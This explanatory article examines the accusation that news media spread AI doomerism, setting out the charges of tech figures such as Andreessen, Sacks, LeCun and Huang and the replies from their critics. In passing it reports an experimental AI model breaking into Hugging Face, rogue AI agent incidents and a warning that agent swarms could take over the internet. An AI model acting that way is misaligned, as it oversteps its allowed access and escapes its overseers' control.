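# The accusation that the media spreads AI doomerism

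## The accusation and the people who make it

Since 2023, a number of technology investors, executives and AI researchers have accused the news media of spreading unwarranted fear of artificial intelligence. The best known are Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z); David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain; and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. They all think the public is more afraid of AI than it should be, but they disagree about who is to blame, and some hardly blame journalists.

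The accusers mainly mean fear of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale. Opponents call people who think AI may well do this "doomers" and their outlook "doomerism", mostly as insults. Fortune (2023) reported that when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Andreessen reposted a thread that began by telling "Doomer people" they had wasted their chance on a "ridiculous stunt". The label has since become somewhat less insulting. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses it without quotation marks.

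Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little new regulation. Some belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), an online movement that began in 2022. Its adherents believe that the only ethical course is to advance technology, almost regardless of the consequences, according to Fortune (2023).

The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar. Effective altruists try to compare causes numerically. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is critical of both movements, gives the example of comparing money for malaria with money for ending factory farming. Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that some members calculated that they could do the most good by preventing pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI. Some of the movement's donors now fund work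 on existential risk.

### Spring 2023

A few people had worried about the dangers of AI for years before newspapers took up the subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to it in 2005. Wealthy entrepreneurs supported such work much as a financier might support the arts, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis that is sympathetic to e/acc. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within about six months three events had put the risk of extinction on front pages.

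In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published an open letter. The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI.

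In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, announced that he had left Google. He told the New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

At the end of the same month, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and leaders at Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was brief because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. Newspapers could therefore print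 the statement in full without telling readers how AI might kill people.

People who build or study AI were behind all three events. Those who blame the press for the alarm therefore have to explain the role these people played, and they have done so in different ways.

### Sensationalism, vested interest and funding

The sensationalism charge is that news outlets themselves exaggerate AI's dangers, for attention or out of hostility to the industry. Sacks makes it when he complains about how "the media" treats people who leave AI companies with a warning. Andreessen comes close to it in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which attacks "doomers". *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) described the essay as a 7,000-word manifesto. In it, Andreessen treats the alarm as a moral panic, a wave of public fear out of proportion to the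 threat.

The vested-interest charge is that the press passes on fear that companies or professional critics spread for their own gain. Accusers usually suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and the rules end up protecting those companies from rivals. In their account, large AI laboratories talk up the danger, governments respond with licences and mandatory tests, and small or open-source competitors cannot afford to comply.

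Ng made this charge in an interview in October 2023. He blames companies and treats the press only as their channel. LeCun often does the same, though he also blames campaigners. Huang, too, has mostly criticized prominent people who tell end-of-the-world stories about AI. Calling these men critics of the media is a little misleading, although people regularly treat their remarks as media criticism.

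People with quite different politics share the suspicion, including accelerationists, who want less scrutiny of the industry, and Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who wants more. Within days of the extinction statement, Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

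The funding charge is that donors worried about existential risk pay for alarming coverage. Sacks claims that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires has manufactured American distrust of AI. A narrower version of the charge concerns reporters' pay. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, pays fellows to work in newsrooms for several months. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a fellow's story that mentioned the institute, and NBC added a disclosure. The conservative press has also criticized such funding, for instance in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The New York Post went further, claiming that effective altruism had 80 journalists "embedded" in major newsrooms.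 A furious rebuttal, *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, replies that the figure depends on how one counts, and that nobody worries about the number of Mormon or vegetarian reporters.

Each charge needs its own evidence. A reporter can avoid sensationalism by quoting a chief executive accurately and still advance that executive's lobbying. A reporter on a donor-funded fellowship can write a story that is entirely true.

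### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is a founding text of sorts for the accusers' outlook. It appeared on a16z's website on 16 October 2023 and begins with the sentence "We are being lied to." According to Andreessen, the lies are that technology takes jobs, deepens inequality, ruins the environment and threatens the future. He writes, "We are told to be pessimistic," and traces modern nightmares about Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator to the myth of Prometheus.

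Andreessen argues instead that everything good comes from growth, and that technology is its only perpetual source because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He says AI could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics. On these premises, pessimism that slows AI down leads to deaths, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder".

In a section near the end headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under names including "existential risk", which he lists first, "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also counts bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture, the "ivory tower" and the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding possible harm ahead of acting, as enemies. He thinks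 people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and that techno-optimists should help them out of it.

Journalists are not on the list, and the words "press", "media" and "journalist" appear nowhere in the essay. Andreessen never says who is lying. He attacks institutions that were once "truth-seeking" and are now "compromised", as well as "speech control and thought control". Readers who already distrust newspapers can include them among those institutions, but Andreessen doesn't. His closing list of "patron saints" even includes Louis Rossetto, a co-founder of the magazine Wired. a16z later presented the manifesto as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology", again without saying whose narrative it was. Although the essay is good evidence of how Andreessen thinks about pessimism, it offers little evidence that he blames reporters for it.

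*Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, a review in Axios, describes the manifesto's case for AI's benefits as powerful but its list of enemies as self-defeating, since Andreessen's own firm has a written code of ethics and he sits on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust and safety staff.

### e/acc and the Forbes article

The first two "patron saints" on Andreessen's list are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the accounts of e/acc's founders on the social network X. "Beff Jezos" announced the movement in May 2022, in a post he admits was something of a "shitpost". Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, were among those who took an interest. E/acc supporters call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. According to The New Atlantis, Bayeslord has insisted that the movement values technical work on making AI reliable and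 also wants "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

Guillaume Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, explained his thinking on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He recalled that around the end of 2021, pessimism about the future was spreading because algorithms amplified it. He considers this "doom mindset" destructive because it is "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes that future more likely. He thinks optimism works the same way, so he set out to engineer a viral form of it. If he is right, a frightening article does harm even when it is accurate, which is a much stronger complaint than sensationalism. But he blames algorithms here rather than newspapers.

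Another cause of his quarrel with journalists was a Forbes article by Emily Baker-White. Published on 1 December 2023, it identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a hardware startup, Extropic. According to Verdon, the reporters compared recordings of his voice, searched securities filings and contacted his investors. The account had just reached 50,000 followers when they told him that his identity was a matter of public interest.

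Verdon said he confirmed the story because "they had me cornered". He called it doxxing, the exposure of private information against a person's will. He argued that anonymity had let e/acc speak "truth to power" by pointing out that some proposals from the leading AI companies might serve regulatory capture by means of "doomer-ism". Now, he said, those in power would know where to apply pressure to silence him. He said that if everyone who challenges incumbents loses their anonymity once their following reaches a certain size, the practice amounts to "a speech suppression mechanism".

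The pro-technology publication Pirate Wires (2023) responded more angrily the day after the article appeared. It called the article a "hit job", complained that Baker-White had "wildly implied" a kinship between Verdon's posts and white supremacy, and named Tan and Andreessen as the real targets. It also asked whether anyone in tech should ever speak with Forbes again. A week later Verdon and Bayeslord discussed the affair with sympathetic hosts and guests on *E36* (2023), an episode of the technology podcast Upstream.

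Very little of this concerns AI risk. Verdon criticizes Forbes for exposing him and AI companies over "doomer-ism." The affair does show a belief that reporters are hostile and that people in technology would do better to talk elsewhere.

### The industry's own outlets

*All-In*, which bills itself as the number one podcast in the world, is hosted by four venture capitalists, including Sacks. In September 2026, three days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, they released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* quotes from the episode. "The media's calling him a whistleblower," Sacks objected, and asked what evidence Coxon had brought that people did not already have. Chamath Palihapitiya speculated about the "game theory" of a psyop, and Jason Calacanis wondered whether Coxon was "a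 rogue agent". Sacks concluded that certain groups wanted to shape public opinion to get a federal department of AI. His question about evidence is fair, since a resignation shows sincerity at most, but the quoted remarks offer even less evidence of a plot.

*The a16z Show* is the house podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups. The firm had earlier published a short-lived website called Future, in 2021. It says the show's hosts talk about technology "with the people building it". The show's tone tends to be utopian.

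*TBPN*, the Technology Business Programming Network, began in October 2024 as the *Technology Brothers Podcast*. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, come from startups. They stream for three hours every weekday, conduct friendly interviews with executives and bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) reported about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, a small audience that includes many founders and investors. The show provides an alternative to alarming coverage more than it argues against it. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an experimental model had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, Hays remarked that wherever there is fear, there is also an opening for commercial solutions.

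OpenAI bought *TBPN* on 2 April 2026, for more than $100 million according to Columbia Journalism Review. In OpenAI's announcement (2026), the executive Fidji Simo promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. In the same message, she said that the show would report to Chris Lehane, within the company's strategy organisation, and that she wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing. According to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI.

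Companies have long done this. In the 1950s, General Electric sponsored a radio and television series presented by Ronald Reagan. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Michigan Public that it can backfire, because audiences may take an outlet less seriously if they see it as a company organ. This case is awkward for another reason, which is that the company that complained to NBC about who was paying a reporter now owns a talk show about its own industry.

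### Events from 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the open letter asking for a pause.
- May 2023: Hinton's departure from Google becomes public, and AI leaders sign the extinction statement.
- June 2023: Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World".
- October 2023: Ng accuses large AI companies of exploiting the fear of extinction, and Andreessen publishes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
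- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, and accelerationists blame "doomers".
- December 2023: Forbes identifies Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon.
- October 2024: Coogan and Hays launch the show that becomes *TBPN*.
- November 2025: Sacks attacks the "Doomer Industrial Complex".
- April 2026: OpenAI buys *TBPN*.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and the hosts of *All-In* ask whether his warning is a "psyop".

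## The accusers' case: panic, business motives and paid coverage

### Andreessen on panics, Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on a16z's website in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He was thinking more of legislators than of newspaper readers. Later that month he said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and that he felt he couldn't let it continue, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023).

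The essay discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last and adds another danger, that China might win the AI race.

He begins by arguing that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. His evidence is Pessimists Archive, a project that documents old scares about new inventions.

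Andreessen then asks who gains, borrowing economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted the United States to ban alcohol because they thought it harmful, while bootleggers welcomed a ban because it removed their legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the Bootleggers are people who stand to profit from new rules, especially AI companies that want protection from startups and open-source rivals. He argues that the Baptists' moral case helps the Bootleggers get the rules they want. His main example is banking after 2008. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but he says those banks are now much larger.

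Andreessen says little against the press in his essay. He writes that a cynic would suspect some apparent Baptists of also being Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and "media outlets" pay them to attack AI. He also jokes that no newspaper story about AI panic is complete without a picture of the Terminator, and remarks on how much coverage the believers are getting. He was milder still in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, where he said that journalists want both to report the truth objectively and to speak truth to power, and that these aims conflict. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, called this "very gracious to the media".

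The historical argument has some merit. If people panicked over radio and cars, then the amount of public fear is weak evidence that a technology is dangerous. But an archive of false alarms can't show that this alarm is false. It leaves out warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, so nobody can use it to work out what share of alarms were mistaken. Even a complete record would be a poor guide to extinction, since nobody would survive to record a warning that came true. Andreessen partly concedes the point, writing that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about".

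Andreessen's banking example also weakens his argument. The financial crisis was real, and the reformers were right that the banks were dangerous. If large banks then shaped the law to their advantage, legislators should write rules carefully, but it doesn't follow that there was nothing to regulate. Andreessen himself says that Bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

Andreessen proposes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. By the same test, an investor who profits from AI companies is suspect when he plays down the danger. Andreessen's essay ends with a promise that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. Thompson told him he was wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they "talk their book", meaning that they argue for whatever they have invested in. Andreessen replied sarcastically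 that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow", and added that he avoids naming particular companies because regulators oversee his firm. But a firm with investments across the whole sector gains from light regulation whether or not its founder names a company.

Andreessen acknowledges that attacking people's motives isn't enough, so he also argues that AI cannot want to kill anyone. He says it did not evolve in a struggle for survival, isn't alive, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Critics usually reply that the fear doesn't depend on AI being alive. A chess program has no feelings about chess but will still beat an opponent who is trying to win. People who worry about extinction think a far more capable system could similarly pursue a badly chosen objective despite human resistance.

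Andreessen's complaint that the doomers offer no testable hypothesis is better. They predict something without precedent, and they often can't say what observation would change their minds. His own certainty that it will never happen has the same weakness. He then returns to motives, suggesting that some AI builders confess guilt to advertise how important their work is, and that "AI risk" has become an apocalyptic cult. Either could be true of particular people, but that wouldn't be evidence of how dangerous AI is.

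### Ng's charge against the large companies

Andrew Ng made the Bootlegger accusation without the arguments about history and cults. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that certain large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he did not name anyone. One obvious candidate was Altman. Ng had taught him machine learning at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023).

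The mechanism he has in mind is plausible. Anyone can download an open-source model, alter it and run it privately. If a law made developers responsible for what users do with their models, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could monitor customers and pay lawyers. A group that gives its model away could do neither, so the law would remove a free competitor.

Hinton replied on X within days that Ng was calling the extinction risk a big-tech conspiracy, and that one "datapoint" that didn't fit was his own departure from Google to speak freely about the risk. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear, but a weaker one to the claim that they exploit it. LeCun, then still at Meta, responded with the second claim. He cast Hinton and Bengio as Baptists, in Andreessen's terms, by telling Hinton that the two were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to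 protect their businesses by banning open research and open models.

LeCun was also more careful than Ng about accusing others of dishonesty. Ng had accused big technology companies of "lying", according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. LeCun said he had never used that word. He thought some of the companies' leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that a "superiority complex" led them to believe they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. He also pointed out that at least one large company was releasing its models openly. That company was Meta, his employer, which had its own reasons to oppose rules against open models.

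Most heads of big technology companies have played down the fear that AI will cause extinction, although they should be spreading it if Ng is right that it serves their companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. Later that year Huang told the New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Some executives did voice concern. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, and Google's Sundar Pichai told CBS in 2023 that humanity could lose control of the technology. But up to the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said outright that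 AI might end humanity.

The warnings came mainly from the specialised laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their behaviour only partly fits Ng's theory. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he can't have invented the idea to defeat open-source competitors. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. A company that had been frightening people to get regulated would presumably have welcomed the bill. Ng could answer that companies want rules that they help write and that fall on others, and their opposition to one failed bill doesn't rule that out.

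He still held this view in August 2026, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that the laboratories which had warned of extinction were now lobbying for laws to "crack down on open-weight models", which are models whose parameters anyone can download. Hinton, on the same stage, granted that fearmongering and financial incentives exist, but he thought the incentives mostly run the other way. He said that all industries would like to escape regulation, as tobacco did, and that the AI industry has spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is a brake, when it is really a steering wheel. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, also quoted the third panellist, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, who criticized the press directly. "I think journalism is not helping in this discourse," she said. She was complaining that the argument over open and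 closed models had become a crude choice between two extremes, which is a different complaint from saying that the press spreads fear of extinction.

### LeCun and Huang in 2026

By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and become executive chairman of AMI Labs. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* he told people not to listen to the chief executives of AI companies, because they profit when their products seem powerful. He thinks today's systems are still poor at reasoning and will not reach human level for quite a while. He also said that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because "they've read" that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction, but he did not say where they had read it.

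LeCun went further in an interview with Fortune that October, saying he had "zero concerns" about extinction or the year's incidents with rogue AI agents, which he blamed on bad engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". He said Amodei and Altman scare the public and hurt their own industry when they talk about AI killing everyone, and he called such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

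These two interviews are hard to reconcile. If executives exaggerate their products' power to sell them, talk of extinction is a sales technique. But if such talk is terrible marketing and Amodei is deluded, he is sincere, and the vested interest explains very little. LeCun could say that executives oversell their models for money and that some have also come to believe the frightening version. That would be a reasonable view, but it would no longer be an accusation that they stir up fear for profit.

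LeCun has a commercial interest too. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" for industry. These systems are meant to learn how the world behaves, and AMI Labs is betting that they can overcome the limits LeCun sees in today's models. That bet looks better if Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are nearing a dead end than if they are nearing superhuman ability. But LeCun held similar views long before he founded the company, so his interest doesn't prove that he is insincere.

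Huang was blunter about motives. He told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and that people building AI while predicting doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He immediately added that he didn't know their motives. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, also reported Huang's more specific suspicion that the companies really want to escape existing laws. Huang warned against exempting them because of a "doomsday narrative".

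Ng accuses the laboratories of wanting new laws that would burden their rivals, while Huang accuses the same laboratories of wanting to escape existing laws that bind them. A company might want both, for instance a licence that also shields it from lawsuits. But Amodei has publicly asked the industry to slow down and accept independent safety evaluators, and neither theory explains this well. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang has also suggested that some of the talk serves to win business for cybersecurity firms.

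If that is a reason for suspicion, it applies to Nvidia. On 28 September 2026, about a week after the CBS interview, the company released a platform for monitoring and confining AI agents. A vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in if laboratories had used it early on. Hong pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism* (2026) that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, and that defences against rogue agents would need chips as well. Huang calls safety "paramount" and treats it as an engineering problem. He thinks governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm.

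Huang's best argument is against Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. When the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about it, Huang replied that it had no basis in research, and that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it. Hinton more or less agrees. He had told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. Newspapers that print the figure without that remark make it seem more precise than it is. But the same lack of evidence weakens Huang's own figure of "0%". His covers only the years to 2030, which makes it easier to defend than a permanent zero, but it isn't based on a calculation either.

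Huang also told Klein that frightening predictions are "hurtful" because they could put young people off going to college. LeCun says much the same about high school students, and so does Ng, citing two students who contacted him. One had become depressed while using ChatGPT, wondering why she should bother learning to write as well as it did. The other asked which degrees would still be relevant in three years. The harm is believable, but these are anecdotes, and the first student was reacting to the product rather than to anything in the news.

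### Donors and newsrooms

In the Fortune interview LeCun also mentioned that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving. Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, but LeCun says he is "totally into it". The marriage links a donor organisation to an AI company, but it doesn't show the link between donors and newspapers that the funding charge depends on.

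Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has mapped the donors behind the organisations that warn of extinction and criticized how reporters cover the subject. LeCun has complained of "wealthy-yet-terrified donors". Sacks made the charge most loudly, in November 2025, when he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he put at $1 billion.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the money reached newsrooms or whether it changed what they printed. Donors who worry about AI also fund technical research, university posts and policy work, and a research grant doesn't directly produce news coverage. Grants may affect coverage indirectly, because funded organisations employ experts who have time to answer reporters' calls. That gives them an advantage over unpaid critics, but chip companies and venture capital firms also have press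 offices.

The Tarbell Center offers a more direct test, since it pays people who write the news. It has paid a fellow at NBC News and supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, according to a Semafor article excerpted in Roush's *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (2025). In October 2025 the NBC fellow wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents. One of those opponents was the Future of Life Institute, which is also one of Tarbell's funders, and OpenAI complained to NBC about that connection.

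The company had a point, because readers who learn that a company has mistreated an organisation would want to know if that organisation helps to pay the reporter. NBC did disclose the funding. OpenAI declined to comment when Semafor asked about the complaint.

Tarbell replied that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and that attempts to discredit the fellows proved why journalism needs such funding. It says on its website, the Washington Examiner reported, that neither it nor its donors have editorial control, and that it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

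A firewall can stop a donor from altering a story, but the donor still has influence because it pays for the reporter's job. A newsroom with an extra AI reporter will run more stories about AI, and a fund that selects for "understanding of AI" has to decide what counts as understanding. Critics of the fellowship are right to ask about this. But the NBC story is a poor example of bought doomerism, because it was about how OpenAI treated its critics in a legal dispute, which would be news whether or not AI can ever threaten humanity.

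AI companies also put money into newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft committed up to $10 million in cash and software credits to a Lenfest Institute for Journalism programme for local news organisations. In May 2025 the Lenfest Institute (2025) announced that ProPublica, the Dallas Morning News, the Baltimore Banner, the Boston Globe's parent company and an Arizona State University project would join. OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes how the company also offers more than 50 news organisations access to its products through the American Journalism Project.

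Lenfest's fellows are engineers who build AI tools for the business, while Tarbell's fellows report and write, so Tarbell's donors are more directly connected to what gets published. But a newspaper that comes to rely on OpenAI's software and grants has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which can outlast a fellowship of a few months. Neither arrangement shows that anyone slanted an article. If NBC should have made a disclosure to its audience about the Future of Life Institute, a newspaper with an OpenAI-funded engineer should make one to its readers when it writes about OpenAI.

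## The opposing case: the industry raised the alarm and the press reported it

Some critics of the accusation defend the coverage. They argue that the people who build AI keep warning about it in public, and that reporters who ignored these warnings would be failing at their job. Other critics agree that the coverage is overblown but think reporters trust the industry too much, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

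### Warnings from the people who build AI

Dario Amodei has given reporters several alarming predictions to cover. He warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He has put the chance that AI has a catastrophic impact on civilisation at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) quotes that passage with exasperation. Altman and Musk joined him in urging a slowdown around the same time, according to *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). If the heads of three airlines said that their planes might be unsafe, newspapers would report it, and few people would accuse the newspapers of stirring up fear of flying.

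Some commentators conclude that AI executives have only themselves to blame for the public's fear. Maney (2026), a marketing consultant, makes this argument in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*. Altman had complained that people were slower to take up AI than he expected, and Huang that sceptics were scaring off investment. Maney answers that a new product catches on when it works reliably and people understand why they need it. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, inventors had been trying for years, so the public was ready to believe in aeroplanes. AI executives instead present what Maney calls "a leap attached to a threat" by telling people that they should already have software agents doing half their work, or that they will soon have no work at all.

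His argument is mainly about jobs, so it explains resentment of AI better than it explains fear of extinction. He also exaggerates a forecast by one of the executives he blames for frightening people. He writes that Amodei foresees AI destroying half of all white-collar jobs, but Amodei's warning was about entry-level ones.

AI executives also blame each other. In April 2026 Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis", just after Anthropic had unveiled a model so powerful that it gave only a few chosen partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism hadn't helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He was making the vested-interest charge against another AI company's chief executive. Altman knows the business well, but Amodei is his competitor, and Altman had signed the extinction statement himself.

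Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, asked the whole industry to speak more carefully that month. A man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities had found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, reported that Lehane considered some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said it had consequences. Lehane objected both to people who promise everyone a beachside home and to the "doomers". He thought AI companies should explain much better how the technology will benefit people.

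Lehane's appeal makes sense only if what the industry says affects how frightened people are, so it supports the defence of the press. But as advice, it doesn't address whether Amodei's warnings are true. If they are, he should keep making them, even if they make AI unpopular.

Reporters still have to do more than repeat what executives say. Sharp points out that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, a language model primitive by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. He would like people to treat the leading AI developers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". One false alarm doesn't refute a new warning about much more capable systems, but a reporter could mention it alongside that warning. Pointing out that warnings are news rebuts the claim that journalists made the fear up, but not the vested-interest charge, which assumes that journalists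 quote the companies accurately.

### Criti-hype

The second answer relies on criti-hype, meaning criticism or alarm that advertises a technology by taking its makers' claims about its power at face value. Suppose a company says that its next model could escape human control. A worried columnist repeats the claim, which nobody has checked, and demands action. The column is hostile to the company, but it leaves readers believing that the company makes something of almost unlimited power.

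In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and investors at that price want to hear that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. An earlier essay in Undark, responding to the extinction statement, made a similar point: "Doomsaying is great marketing." Emily Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

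Criti-hype differs from regulatory capture in that it influences investors and customers rather than legislators. It also doesn't require anyone to lie, and Serazio says talk of AI doom helps sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to. Hinton's reply to Ng, that he left Google to speak freely, therefore does not rebut the criti-hype argument.

However, the idea that warnings of doom attract money is hard to test. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone screams that AI will kill us all. But the models also improved over those years, which would have attracted money anyway. Lennard admits that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026. The same warning might attract a venture capitalist and put off a customer, as Maney and LeCun both think it does.

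These critics disagree about what reporters get wrong. Karl Bode, who writes the newsletter The Fine Print, blames the media's business model. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), he says that media dependent on advertising went into a "hysterical froth" over an unsubstantiated claim, and that their coverage left out words such as "corruption" and "deregulation". He thinks extinction stories let outlets seek clicks without challenging anyone powerful. He accepts that criminals could use AI agents to develop bioweapons or attack a power grid, and that some of the fear about automated hacking is genuine.

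The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists defer to the people who make the technology because they assume those people must know best. He gives an example from the BBC programme Newsnight, where Hinton said that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Building a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse or survive, and Ball wants interviewers to ask where that expertise comes from.

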